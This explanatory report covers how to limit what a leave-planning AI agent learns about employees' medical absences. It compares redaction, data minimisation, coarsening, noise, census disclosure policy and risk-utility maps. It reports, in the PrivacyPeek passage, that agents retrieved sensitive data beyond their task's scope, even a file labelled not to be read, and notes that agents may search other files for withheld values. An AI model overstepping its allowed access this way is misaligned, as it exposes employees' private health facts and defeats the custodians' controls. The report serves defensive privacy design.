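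The mathematical guarantee for tables does not extend to text. A table's totals include every sum that connects its cells, so a computer can prove that the published figures are consistent with any count from 0 to 8. Nobody can list every fact that might suggest an illness, so an intruder test can provide evidence of safety but not proof.

People also disagree about what to remove. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) labelled 200 documents and compared their labels with the judgements of 85 participants. The participants agreed with 89.4 per cent of the redactions labelled mandatory, but with only 47.7 per cent of those that depended on context. A clinic's address in a taxi booking would probably belong to the second group.

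Automated redaction also struggles to remove sensitive information without destroying useful content. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) lists 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from 514 texts, most of them corporate and government emails, and tests how many a model can still infer after redaction. Masking individual words and phrases removed only 36 to 52 per cent of the sensitive statements, depending on the model that did the masking. Rewriting the texts removed more, but it also destroyed more of the useful content. The most protective combination, in which GPT-5-mini rewrote each text twice, removed 80.9 per cent of the sensitive statements but preserved only 37.6 per cent of the harmless ones.

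The choice of test also affects how secure a redaction appears. In *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026), an attacking model recovered fewer than 10 per cent of the redacted words. That measure counts only exact matches, so an attacker who wrote "cancer" where the original said "lymphoma" would get no credit, although the employee would have lost most of the protection. Jeon and colleagues tested whether a reader could still infer a statement, which is closer to what the department needs to know.

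Redaction is even harder when text arrives gradually. GPT-4.1-nano removed 64.1 per cent of the sensitive statements when Jeon and colleagues gave it each text all at once, but 55.2 per cent when they gave it the text in pieces. It missed some details because only later passages showed that they were sensitive. The leave-planning agent receives messages over days or weeks, so the department would have to recheck old messages as new ones arrived.

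### Searching for the least a model needs

In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) removed as much of the text as possible, then restored details until the model could do its task as well as it had with the full text. Most redaction instead starts with the full text and removes what looks sensitive.

For each message, a model first identified the personal details, such as names, places and dates. The search could then keep, abstract or redact each detail. Abstracting coarsens the detail, for example by replacing "New York" with "a city in the U.S." Redacting replaces it with a label that shows only its type.

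The search first tested each detail separately, and kept the detail as written if both abstracting and redacting it spoiled the answer. It then applied the strongest protection still available to all the other details at once. If the answer was no longer good enough, the search relaxed the protection on one detail by one step, for example from redacted to abstracted, and tried again. It stopped at the first version that gave a good enough answer.

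A message with *n* adjustable details has 3ⁿ possible versions, so Zhou and colleagues trained a small model to judge which of two versions was more private, and their search tried the more private versions first. The small model agreed with human judges 71 per cent of the time, and 89 per cent of the time when at least four-fifths of the judges agreed with each other.

The messages came from four datasets. ShareGPT (176 messages) and WildChat (139) contain real conversations with chatbots. MedQA (108) and CaseHOLD (110) contain multiple-choice questions on medicine and law, respectively. For the conversations, GPT-4o judged whether the answer was as good as the one to the full message. For the questions, the model had to choose the correct answer five times in a row. Zhou and colleagues ran the search for nine models, five of which appear here.

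| Model | Conversations: redacted | Conversations: abstracted | Conversations: kept | Questions: redacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 98.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

The more capable models could usually work without most of the personal details, while the smallest needed most of them. This is encouraging for firms that use a powerful outside model, because the model that poses the greater risk of exposure also needs less information. However, the multiple-choice results are probably too optimistic, because Zhou and colleagues used only questions that all nine models could already answer reliably, and they acknowledge that some test material may have appeared in the models' training data.

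They also asked two other models to recover the missing details from the edited text. The models recovered 2.7 to 7.7 per cent of the redacted details and 5.6 to 14.9 per cent of the abstracted ones, depending on the dataset. Those rates are low, but the models could use only the message. Wen and Li's agents, which could also search the web, identified many speakers even after masking, so the department should expect higher recovery rates in its own test.

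Zhou and colleagues also tested whether models could predict which details they needed without a search. The models usually kept more than the search run for GPT-5 had found necessary. They tended to abstract details they didn't need instead of redacting them, even when the instructions explained that redaction gave stronger protection. The department therefore shouldn't rely on the leave-planning agent to predict which details it needs. Some predictions hid more than the search had without spoiling the answer, so the search did not always find the minimum.

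Running this search on live records would defeat its purpose, because the model has to see the full, unedited message to produce the answer that the others are compared with. As in an intruder test, the department could instead use invented records, or old records with an approved model, and then turn the results into a fixed rule for new records.

The conversation results also depend on software that restores the original details in the model's answer. The leave planner could similarly work with "employee 1", and the firm's software could restore the lawyer's name in a message to the manager. But if the software also restored the name in a booking form, the staffing company would receive it. The department would have to decide which details to restore for each recipient.

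*Minim* (2026) applies similar ideas to agents. It scores each item on an agent's screen by how sensitive it is and how necessary it is to the task, then keeps, abstracts or removes the item before anything leaves the user's device. In tests on web pages, it substantially reduced unnecessary disclosure while keeping the information the agent needed to act.

*ToolMinimize* (2026) removes unnecessary personal data from the calls that agents make to tools. In 90 scenarios with three models, its first version reduced its measure of exposure by 81.2 to 92.0 per cent, and the agents still completed every task. This version could not remove anything from a field that the task required, so it left a mention of a "recent job loss" in the body of an email. A second version, which also edited free text, reduced exposure by 85.1 to 95.6 per cent. The notes field on the staffing company's booking form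 would need the second version.

### Gaps that attract attention

A visible gap can reveal that a record contained something sensitive, just as a selective refusal can. The department should therefore remove the reason for absence from every record, not just the medical ones.

Language models can also draw attention to a gap by describing what they removed. Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Nothing to See Here*, tested six models on 100 tasks in which a user asked for a detail to go into a document and later withdrew it. About half of the finished texts mentioned the removal, and a reader who saw only the text could recover the detail from about 13 per cent of them. For example, a manager who read "I removed the medical detail" would learn why a lawyer was away. When the instructions warned that the recipient would see the entire reply, 36.4 per cent of the texts still mentioned the removal.

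For the same task, 64.6 per cent of texts mentioned the removal when the user withdrew the detail partway through, and 35.6 per cent mentioned the exclusion when the user ruled it out from the start. An instruction not to mention something can therefore prompt the model to mention it. This is another reason to remove any explanation of why information is missing before the agent sees the record.

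### Guesses and substitutes

An agent may also guess missing information. If the return date is missing, the leave planner could estimate one from the lawyer's earlier absences and enter it in the booking form as a fact. If the reason for the leave is missing, a guess might harm the lawyer even if it is wrong.

The recovery tests measure how well a model guesses when asked to, so they don't show how often a working agent guesses unprompted. But Zhou and colleagues' attackers made fewer attempts to recover redacted details than abstracted ones, so an agent may guess less often when given a plain label than when given a vague description. For a detail the agent needs, such as the return date, the department could use a label with an instruction to ask a person. The label should be the same whatever the reason for withholding the date.

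The redaction software can introduce false details. Jeon and colleagues found that 3.36 per cent of the statements in texts rewritten by GPT-4.1 had no support in the originals. Some of these may have been deliberate substitutions, such as a different name for a real person. Even so, the leave planner could not distinguish an invented name from a real one, and might try to arrange cover for somebody who did not exist.

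Agents can also retrieve information that the department thought it had withheld. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 1,182 invented cases, all of which they could complete without opening anything outside the task's scope. The agents still retrieved sensitive data from outside that scope in 6.8 to 52.0 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The tests covered behaviour such as opening a spreadsheet with the same name as the requested document, requesting every field in a record when the task needed only two, and reading a file whose name included an instruction not to read it.

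Agents that completed more tasks generally retrieved more unnecessary data, but not always. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 86.5 per cent of the tasks and went outside the scope in 52.0 per cent of cases, while GPT-5.1 completed 85.7 per cent and did so in 20.6 per cent. Instructions to protect privacy prevented only a small share of the unnecessary retrieval. None of the cases required the agent to replace information that a custodian had removed. An agent missing information it needs has another reason to look elsewhere, so it could go outside the scope more often.

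For the leave planner, deleting the reason for absence from the personnel file would achieve little if the agent could open the payroll, where sick pay reveals the same fact. The department should therefore search for the fact with the agent's own tools and permissions. If it finds another copy or a strong clue, it can redact that too, but removing the agent's access to that source is more reliable because it doesn't depend on finding every revealing phrase.

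## Coarsening values and changing them at random

Suppression removes a value even when a less precise one might have been enough for the agent's task. A custodian can instead coarsen the value, which makes it less detailed but keeps it true, or perturb it, which may make it false. A researcher studying thousands of records can often work with either. An agent arranging cover for one lawyer can sometimes manage with a vague date, but a false one may lead it to book the wrong days.

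### Less detailed but still true

A value hierarchy lists increasingly general descriptions of the same thing. For an address, the levels might be city, state and country, and a custodian coarsens the address by moving it up one or more levels. The personnel department could use hierarchies like these:

| Information | Exact | Coarser | Coarsest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return date | 16 June | Week of 15 June | June |
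| Length of absence | 94 days | Three to four months | More than a month |
| Calendar entry | "Infusion, 10 am" | "Medical appointment, morning" | "Unavailable, morning" |

Coarsening a value protects a fact only if the custodian moves far enough up the hierarchy. "Medical appointment" hides the treatment but reveals that the absence is medical. The department wants to hide that too, so the custodian has to use "unavailable".

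The custodian can replace exact numbers with bands, such as ages 30–39. An open-ended top band, such as "more than 90 days", protects the person with the longest absence, whose exact figure colleagues might recognise. *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer*, a guide from the Population Reference Bureau, also counts rounding and merging small areas as coarsening.

Experiments by Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li showed that language models can often work without exact personal details, but that attacking models recovered coarsened details more often than redacted ones.

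### Merging the small cell

The department can protect the medical-leave table by merging Legal with Engineering:

| Department | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Engineering and Legal | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Site total | 20 | 28 | 48 |

No cell is now below 5, and every number is true. A reader with no other information can conclude only that Legal at North has between 0 and 8 people on medical leave, the same range as when the department hid four cells.

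The drawback is that nobody can see either department's figures separately. This would be a serious loss for a manager planning cover, because an engineer can't take a lawyer's hearing. The department could merge the sites instead, leaving totals of 21, 18 and 9 for the three departments. That would suit the head of Legal, but not an insurer that wanted to compare sites.

Anyone who received both versions could combine them to get the earlier table with four hidden cells. The range for Legal at North would still be 0 to 8, but with other pairs of merged tables, someone could find a small count by subtracting one from the other. The department therefore has to check each new version against those it has already released.

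Merging also fails against some readers with outside knowledge. A manager who knows that seven engineers at North are on medical leave can subtract 7 from 8 to get Legal's count. If managers are likely to know that figure, Sales would be a better partner for Legal, giving merged counts of 13 and 17. The department should also merge the same departments every time. If it merged them only when a count was small, the merging would reveal that someone was in a small group.

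Rounding keeps the departments separate but needs more care with an agent. Rounded to the nearest 5, the count for Legal at North becomes 0, and the agent might tell a manager that nobody there is on medical leave. Engineering's counts become 5 and 10 but its total becomes 20, so an agent that added them would find an apparent mistake. The department could avoid both problems by writing "0 to 2" instead of 0 and "3 to 7" instead of 5. A colleague who sees one empty desk still couldn't tell whether the absence was medical, but other readers would learn that the count was very small.

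### Small random changes to counts

Barnardisation is one of the simplest forms of perturbation. It takes its name from the statistician George Barnard, who suggested small random adjustments for the 1971 British census. In the standard version, the office treats each non-zero cell inside a table as follows:

- It adds 1 with probability *p*/2.
- It leaves the count unchanged with probability 1 − *p*.
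- It subtracts 1 with probability *p*/2.

The office then recalculates the totals from the adjusted cells, so the table still adds up. Increases and decreases are equally likely, so the average error is zero.

With *p* = 0.2, the 1 for Legal at North would have an 80 per cent chance of staying at 1, a 10 per cent chance of becoming 2 and a 10 per cent chance of becoming 0. The method never changes a zero, so a published 1 or 2 proves that the true count was not zero, and the colleague who sees one empty desk can conclude that the absence is medical. The method would therefore fail against this colleague 90 per cent of the time. One Scottish health agency used a variant that sometimes raised zeros to 1, which removes this certainty.

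British censuses stopped using Barnardisation in 2001. One concern was that it often left a count of 1 unchanged. Another was that an office adjusting two overlapping tables separately could publish different values for the same count, which helps a reader work out the original. An agent would make this second weakness easier to exploit. If the department's software drew a new random adjustment for every question, a manager could ask the same question ten times and take the most common answer.

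The cell-key method avoids this by making the adjustment repeatable. The office gives every record a permanent random number, combines the numbers of all the people in a cell into a key, and uses the key to look up the adjustment. The same group of people therefore gets the same adjustment in every table. Statistical agencies outside the United States use the method, and *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, by the privacy consultant Ted, lists it among the alternatives to differential privacy that still rely on noise. However, the office usually adjusts totals separately from the cells inside the table, so the published figures may not add up.

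### Swapped and synthetic records

Other methods change the records before anyone makes a table. In record swapping, an office exchanges some details between pairs of records. PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* describes how the U.S. Census Bureau exchanged the geographic identifiers of certain households with those of similar households nearby.

Suppose the personnel department swapped the sites of two people on medical leave, the lawyer at North and an engineer at South. The counts for Legal would become 0 at North and 9 at South, and the counts for Engineering would become 8 at North and 10 at South. Every total would stay the same, so the head of Legal would still see that nine lawyers were on medical leave. But an agent working from the swapped records would send a replacement lawyer to the wrong site.

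A statistical model can generate synthetic records that imitate patterns in the real data. These can replace the whole file or just its sensitive fields. A personnel file could, for instance, keep each employee's real department and site but contain artificial absence dates. Analysts get realistic data, but a synthetic record can still expose someone if the model copies a rare combination of details. If only one lawyer over fifty at the firm has taken a four-month absence, an artificial record with the same details would look very much like hers.

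### Why an agent can't average out an error

Suppose the department shifts each return date by a whole number of days from −3 to +3, with all seven possibilities equally likely. The average shift is zero and the typical error, measured by the standard deviation, is two days. If a statistician uses all 48 records to estimate the average length of medical leave, the errors largely cancel, and the typical error in the average is:

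2 ÷ √48 ≈ 0.29 days

This is about seven hours, which would rarely matter in a study of staff absence.

The leave-planning agent needs one lawyer's return date, so the error in that date doesn't average out. The date is correct in only one case out of seven. In three cases it is too early, so the replacement leaves before the lawyer comes back and a hearing may be left without a lawyer. In the other three it is too late, and the firm pays for cover it doesn't need. An altered dose would be worse, because an agent that prepared a single altered prescription could harm the patient, even though random changes to thousands of prescriptions might leave the average dose almost the same.

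Statisticians can't ignore the errors either. Perturbation is least accurate for the small groups that most need protection. Adding 1 to a count of 1,000 changes it by 0.1 per cent, while adding 1 to the count for Legal at North doubles it. Swapping preserves some totals but can weaken real relationships in the data, such as a link between working at a particular site and falling ill.

### When altered values are safe for an agent

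Altered values are safe when errors cancel out across many records, when no real decision depends on the values, or when software restores the true values before anyone acts. The recommendations in this table are based on how the errors behave, not on trials with agents.

| Task | Can the agent use altered values? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating average absence across the firm | Yes | Independent errors largely cancel |
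| Writing and testing a scheduling program | Yes | Nobody acts on an artificial record |
| Drafting a message under a stand-in name | Yes, if software restores the name | The recipient sees the true name |
| Booking a replacement lawyer | No | A false date means cover on the wrong days |
| Calculating one person's sick pay | No | The error goes into that person's pay |
| Looking for mistakes in leave records | No | The agent would report the alterations as mistakes |

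The department could create a synthetic workforce file and let the agent practise on it before giving it any real records. The department could also have the agent write an analysis program using the synthetic file, then run the program on the real file itself. The agent can test its program on a synthetic file, which it couldn't do with only a list of column names.

Stand-in names are reversible because the department's software can restore the real ones. A lawyer's stand-in, such as "Robin Vale", must be the same in every document, or the agent could treat one absent lawyer as two. It should also not be the name of anyone at the firm, because if the software failed to restore the real name in a message, the message might name an innocent colleague.

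A consistent stand-in also keeps all the clues about a person together. The agent would still see that Robin Vale was away every third Tuesday and had handed over all hearings until June. Using a new stand-in for each session would make it harder for the agent to build such a profile over months, but the agent would lose useful memories, such as which hearings it had already reassigned.

### Whether to tell the agent

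If the department alters values and doesn't restore them, it has to decide whether to tell the agent. One reason not to is that an agent that knew a date was false might search other files for the true one. In the PrivacyPeek tests, agents often opened data outside their task even when they had everything they needed. The agent might also mention the alteration to somebody who could use that to work out the original value.

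The reasons for telling the agent about the changes are stronger. An agent that mistakes an altered date for an exact one may act on it, repeat it to a manager as fact, or change an accurate calendar entry to match it. The department should mark the altered fields, state which tasks they are suitable for, and tell the agent whom to ask for a true value, but it doesn't need to reveal how it changed any particular record.

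For a single record, perturbation has little advantage over coarsening once the agent knows how large the error could be. If an altered return date reads 16 June and the shift is at most three days either way, the true date lies between 13 and 19 June. The department could have supplied that range instead, leaving no false date for the agent to copy into a booking form. Perturbation is more useful when the agent needs to analyse many records and coarsening would hide the pattern it is looking for.

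### How the Census Bureau changed its methods

The U.S. Census Bureau has used all three families of disclosure control. According to PRB, it began withholding certain tables for small areas in 1930. In 1970 and 1980, it chose which tables to withhold based on the number of people or households in an area. From 1990 to 2010, it relied mainly on swapping. The National Academies' *Census Data Field Guide for Transportation Applications* (2025) adds that the Bureau used partly synthetic data to protect people in group quarters, such as prisons and student halls.

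After its simulated attack on the 2010 tables, the Bureau switched to differentially private noise for the 2020 census. Ted says the Bureau chose this approach because it kept the statistics more useful than any other option that stopped the attack. The figures were still less accurate than in 2010, and the Bureau was much more open about the errors. Many demographers and social scientists were unhappy with both the data and how the Bureau had handled the change.

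The Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* describes a list of ten methods the Bureau had been considering for 2030 to protect the population counts of census blocks, the smallest areas it reports. The list included suppression, rounding, synthetic data and three versions of swapping.

The Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, ruled out several of these on 4 June 2026 when it banned noise infusion in Department Administrative Order 216-26. The order makes coarsening the preferred method and allows suppression only when the law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability.

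The Department of Commerce defines noise infusion as modifying a dataset by adding random values to some entries. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports from a public session with the Bureau's leaders that the Bureau also treats swapping as noise because it changes values in protected records, even though it doesn't add anything. The Bureau still allows synthetic data for writing code and running simulations, but not as the final protection for a published product.

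Some random methods also remain available. In the usual form of probabilistic rounding, a count of 7 becomes 5 with probability 3/5 and 10 with probability 2/5, so it stays 7 on average. Hart says that the Bureau may use this method, except for the 2030 census, if it approves each product separately. The Bureau could therefore publish a 7 as a 10 by rounding, but not as an 8 by adding noise.

### The argument over accuracy

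The Department says it aims to give the public accurate and objective information. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that Bureau officials also linked the order to public trust, because noise changes published figures in ways that are hard to explain. There is a good argument for this concern, since readers can see that a cell is blank or that an age is in a band, but can't tell an altered count from an exact one. Jarosz and colleagues object that the officials supported their case with anecdotes rather than solid research.

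Critics reply that exact figures make it easier to work out individual records. Ted explains that attacking published tables is like solving a set of equations, and that noise forces the attacker to work with probabilities instead. In the leave table, subtracting Legal at South from the Legal total gives the count for North, 9 − 8 = 1. If each figure could be wrong by 1 in either direction, the subtraction would show only that the count for North was between 0 and 3.

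Without noise, the Bureau has to publish less about small groups or accept more risk to them. *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (Association of Public Data Users, 2026) gives examples of what might disappear. School planners who need the number of children of each age might get only five- or ten-year groups. Even county figures could be hard to publish in places like Kansas, where 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 people. The last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980, and Jarosz and colleagues note that it had less detail on race, no voting-age population and block-level data for only some areas.

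APDU also disputes that the permitted methods are always more accurate, since rounding can distort a figure more than noise does. For example, rounding 7 to the nearest 5 changes it by 2, while Barnardisation would change it by at most 1. The Department's case is stronger on transparency than on accuracy, because a reader who knows the rounding rule can work out the range that contains the true figure.

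The critics also object to how the Department made the decision. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) notes that the order took effect immediately, with no opportunity for public comment. According to Brookings' *What's the noise?*, Senator Elizabeth Warren has questioned whether the Department had enough technical evidence and consulted enough experts.

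### Where implementation stands

The first large test was the American Community Survey, an annual survey of households. The Bureau delayed the release of the one-year estimates for 2025 from the usual early September to 29 October 2026. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of tables with small cells against those of the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence of systematic changes or lost data.

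This is better than many critics feared, but it is a weak test of their argument. Most of the one-year estimates cover only areas with at least 65,000 residents, while the critics worry most about much smaller places. The comparison also covered which figures were available, not whether an attacker could use them to reconstruct individual answers.

The five-year estimates, which combine five years of responses to cover smaller areas, will be more informative. On 4 December 2026, the Census Bureau (2026) said that it was working to release the 2021–2025 estimates in January 2027. These will be only a partial test, because the Bureau protected four of the five years of data under the old rules. The first five-year file entirely without noise will cover 2025–2029.

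The U.S. Census Bureau will change its other products at different speeds. About a dozen states supply employment records under agreements that require noise, and the Bureau will keep adding noise to the resulting statistics until it revises those agreements. For the 2030 census, it plans to publish a demonstration product in mid-2027 and invite comments. An important open question, according to Hart, is how the Bureau will measure disclosure risk now that it can't use differential privacy's formal accounting.

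### What the dispute means for agents

The order governs published statistics, not internal work. It does not cover data that the two bureaus share with each other or with the Bureau of Labor Statistics under certain laws. The U.S. Census Bureau may also keep using internal files that already contain noise, as long as it adds no more noise to new products made from them. The order is therefore not evidence that noisy or synthetic data are unsuitable for an agent's internal analysis.

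The Department's argument for accuracy is more convincing for an agent that acts on individuals than for a census. The argument about trust also applies to the agent, since managers who discovered that the leave planner gave them invented dates might stop relying on its correct answers too.

The critics' argument applies when the agent answers many statistical questions. Suppose a manager asks how many people at North are on medical leave, and later asks the same question but excludes Legal. The exact answers are 20 and 19, so the manager learns that one person in Legal is on medical leave, which is the count the department wanted to protect. Coarsening the insurer's table doesn't prevent this. Ted argues that coarsening and suppression work only for statistics that are already coarse and not too numerous, which would describe the insurer's table but not a year of managers' questions.

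Noise is hard to use in a firm this small, however. An adjustment of 1 would often be too little to hide whether a person is on medical leave, and one large enough to hide it could make a department's count useless for planning. It would be simpler for the department to let the agent give medical-leave figures only for the merged departments, and to supply separate counts of absences for any reason to managers who need to plan cover.

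## Choosing how much detail to release

Suppression, coarsening and perturbation give the personnel department several versions of the same data to choose from, from complete records to bare counts. The department has to compare how much each version discloses with how well the agent can work from it. Statisticians make this comparison with a risk-utility map, a chart that plots each version's disclosure risk against its usefulness.

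### How the map works

Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes (2001), in *Disclosure Risk vs. Data Utility*, developed the R-U confidentiality map for organisations that publish data from confidential sources. The organisation chooses a measure of disclosure risk, *R*, and a measure of usefulness, *U*, then calculates both for every candidate release.

Their main example adds random noise with variance *λ*² to a sample of *n* values that have variance *σ*². A legitimate user wants to estimate the population average. An intruder wants one person's value and knows which record belongs to that person. For each of them, the measure is 1 divided by the mean squared error of their estimate, so a higher number means a more accurate estimate:

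*U* = *n* ÷ (*σ*² + *λ*²)

*R* = 1 ÷ *λ*²

Adding more noise lowers both the usefulness of the data and the disclosure risk. With 200 values and a variance of 1, the unaltered data have a usefulness of 200, but the risk is infinite because an intruder who knows which record to look at can read the value exactly. If the custodian tolerates a risk of 5, a noise variance of 0.21 is enough, and usefulness falls to 165. An intruder who doesn't know which record to look at can do little better than guess the average. The risk is then about 1 even without noise, so the custodian could release the data unaltered.

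A map can also show when further protection is hardly worth the loss of usefulness. Duncan and colleagues plotted the results of an earlier experiment on American housing records, in which researchers tried to re-identify 771 people or households with unusual characteristics. Raising the noise variance from 0.23 times the variance of the data to 9 times cut the data's usefulness from 81 to 10 per cent of its original level, but the share of records re-identified fell only slightly.

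After plotting the candidates on the map, the custodian can discard any that another candidate beats on both measures. Gomatam, Karr and Sanil (2005), in *Data Swapping as a Decision Problem*, call the remaining candidates the risk-utility frontier. One of their examples has 108 candidates, which differ in how many records the office swaps and which details it exchanges. The frontier is usually much smaller than the full set, so people can compare the candidates on it individually.

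The frontier usually contains more than one candidate. Shlomo (2010), in *Releasing Microdata*, compared two ways of protecting a sample of 7,537 people from Israeli census data. Merging 85 place codes into 30 reduced the expected number of correct matches from 1,026 to 572, while randomly changing about 30 per cent of the codes for large places reduced it to 715. Merging was safer, but it weakened the measured association between place and occupation by 33 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for the random changes. Neither method is better on both measures, so the office has to decide how much accuracy the extra safety is worth.

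The comparison is fair only if the custodian tries each method at several settings. Hawes and colleagues point out that comparing suppression of every count below 10,000 with rounding to the nearest 10 would be misleading, because the result would mostly reflect those settings. The department should therefore test several widths of date band before concluding that bands are worse than exact dates.

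### Four options for the leave planner

Suppose the personnel department tests four versions of its absence data on 40 past absences. To measure risk, it asks testers to pick the reason for each absence from a list that includes holiday, training, illness and family leave. This is harder than saying whether an absence was medical. Testers who see none of the versions get 9 of the 40 right. To measure usefulness, the department has the agent plan past rotas and counts how many provide suitable cover for every absence. The scores are invented.

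| What the agent receives | Reasons guessed correctly, out of 40 | Correct rotas |
|---|---|---|
| Full records, including the reason | 40 | 98% |
| Dates with a duration band | 14 | 97% |
| Dates only | 11 | 96% |
| Department counts | 9 | 55% |

"Dates only" gives the days each person will be away during the rota. The duration band adds whether the whole absence will last less than a month, one to three months, or longer. The department counts show how many people will be away each day, without naming them.

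All four options are on the frontier, because each gain in usefulness comes with more risk. If the department also tested dates shifted at random by up to three days, they might score 11 and 70 per cent. The department could discard that option immediately, since "dates only" carries the same risk and produces far more correct rotas.

### Three rules for choosing

One rule is to cap the risk and choose the most useful option below the cap. With a cap of 12 correct guesses, only "dates only" and the department counts are acceptable, and the department chooses "dates only" because 96 per cent of the rotas it produces are correct. A cap of 15 would also allow the duration band, which the department would choose because it raises that figure to 97 per cent. A cap of 10 would leave only the counts. Nearly half the rotas would then be wrong, so the department would probably do better to plan cover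 without the agent.

The department could instead decide how useful the data must be and then minimise disclosure. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li's search for the least detail that a model needs follows this rule. If the firm requires 95 per cent correct rotas, "dates only" is again enough. If it requires 98 per cent, it has to supply the full records. These would expose 26 more reasons than the duration band does for one more percentage point of correct rotas, which is a good reason to question the requirement.

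The third rule weighs expected harm against benefit. Let *b* be the value of one more percentage point of correct rotas, and *h* the harm from one more correct guess. The department chooses the option with the highest value of:

*b* × (percentage of correct rotas) − *h* × (number of correct guesses)

The department doesn't need exact values for *b* and *h*. Adding the duration band adds one point and three guesses, so it is worthwhile only if *b* is more than three times *h*. Replacing the dates with counts removes two guesses and 41 points, so it is worthwhile only if *h* is more than 20.5 times *b*. Between those limits, "dates only" is the best option.

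Weighing harm against benefit makes the trade-off explicit, but it allows many small benefits to justify a serious harm. Managers get better rotas, while the employee whose illness becomes known is harmed. A cap sets a limit that the managers' convenience can't override, so it is the better rule for confidential facts. Weighing harm against benefit is still useful for checking whether a cap is too strict.

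The best option also depends on the task. If a manager only asks how many people short each department will be next month, the agent could answer as accurately from the counts as from the full records. The counts would then be the best option, because they carry the least risk and are just as useful.

### A measured map of anonymised interviews

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) reports real measurements of this kind. The study tested ways of anonymising 53 of the interviews that Anthropic published. An agent had already linked each of these interviews to a particular person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Three models with web search then tried to identify the speakers from the anonymised versions.

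The usefulness measure simulates a researcher trying to connect what people say with who they are. It uses 4,758 pairs of facts, and each pair links a fact about a speaker, such as their occupation, with a fact about how they use AI. A pair counts as preserved only if another model can recover both facts from the edited text.

Li and colleagues' own method, AURA, begins with a standard list of eight attributes, including age, location and occupation. In its adaptive versions, a model with web search also tries to identify the speaker from the original interview, and AURA expands the list to include the kinds of clue that model used. A model then rewrites the text repeatedly until it can no longer infer the listed attributes or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. AURA compares the rewrite with the original to find the risky passages. It then writes several sets of replacements for those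 passages and selects one, leaving the rest of the interview unchanged.

| Method | Usefulness kept | Identified by GPT-5.1 | Identified by GPT-5.4-mini | Identified by Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-removal software | 95.6% | 26 | 40 | 27 |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 96.5% | 24 | 33 | 23 |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 87.0% | 12 | 18 | 11 |
| Older method of repeated rewriting | 66.3% | 11 | 12 | 10 |
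| Adaptive AURA, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 76.1% | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Adaptive AURA, using GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Word-level private rewriting, strictest | 0.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Word-level private rewriting, second strictest | 14.1% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The word-level method replaces words at random under a form of differential privacy. Its strictest setting, which has the smallest epsilon, left nobody identifiable but destroyed every pair of facts. Name-removal software preserved almost everything but left 26 to 40 of the 53 speakers identifiable. The three adaptive versions of AURA that kept the standard list preserved 72 to 76 per cent of the pairs and left 0 to 7 speakers identifiable.

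Two of the methods in the table are easy to discard. Name-removal software did slightly worse than the rewrite with detailed instructions, both on usefulness and against all three attackers. The older rewriting method did worse than Adaptive AURA by a larger margin. Much of Adaptive AURA's privacy advantage came from its longer list of clues. With GPT-4.1 and only the eight standard attributes, AURA left 8 to 14 speakers identifiable. Adding the clues reduced this to 0 to 6, while usefulness fell only from 72.7 to 72.0 per cent. A custodian that finds out which details identify people can therefore reduce the risk with little loss of usefulness.

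The choice among the remaining methods depends heavily on the cap on identified speakers. Suppose a custodian considers only the strongest attacker for each method. With a cap of 20, it would choose the rewrite with short instructions, which preserved 87 per cent of the pairs. With a cap of 7, it would choose adaptive AURA with Qwen, which preserved 76 per cent. With a cap of 5, only the two strictest settings of the word-level method would pass, and the better of them preserved 14 per cent.

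A difference of one or two speakers is too small to support such a sharp distinction. The department's test is also small. With 11 correct guesses out of 40, the true rate could be between about 15 and 44 per cent, so a score just below the cap is weak evidence that the option is safe. The order of the department's options is more reliable than their scores, because a tester who sees the dates and the duration band can infer anything that a tester who sees only the dates can.

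AURA's selection rule is stricter than capping the risk and then choosing the most useful version. It rejects versions that remain too specific in too many ways, then picks the one with the lowest estimated leakage, with usefulness only as a tie-breaker. This suits a public release, which nobody can withdraw. It would suit the leave planner less well, because the department might lose many correct rotas for a tiny reduction in risk.

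Li and colleagues tested texts for researchers to read rather than files for an agent to act on. Other experiments, such as CI-Work, have measured both disclosure and task performance in agents, so a custodian can measure both quantities on the map. But the rules for choosing a point on the map come from statistics, and nobody appears to have tested whether they lead to better decisions about what to include in an agent's context.

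### Whether one number can stand for risk

Some statisticians doubt that a risk-utility map should settle the decision, even in their own field. Cox, Karr and Kinney (2011) argue in *Risk-Utility Paradigms for Statistical Disclosure Limitation* that comparing risk and utility is a powerful way to think about disclosure but an inadequate basis for acting. Karr knew the method well, having earlier helped to write the decision rules in *Data Swapping as a Decision Problem*.

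A single risk score hides differences between intruders. After software removed names, GPT-5.1 could still identify 26 speakers, while GPT-5.4-mini could identify 40. Which intruder poses the greater risk can also depend on the treatment. In Duncan and colleagues' calculations, knowing that someone's value is higher than 99 per cent of the population's helps an intruder greatly when the added noise is small, but only a little when it is large. A treatment that works well against one intruder may therefore work poorly against another.

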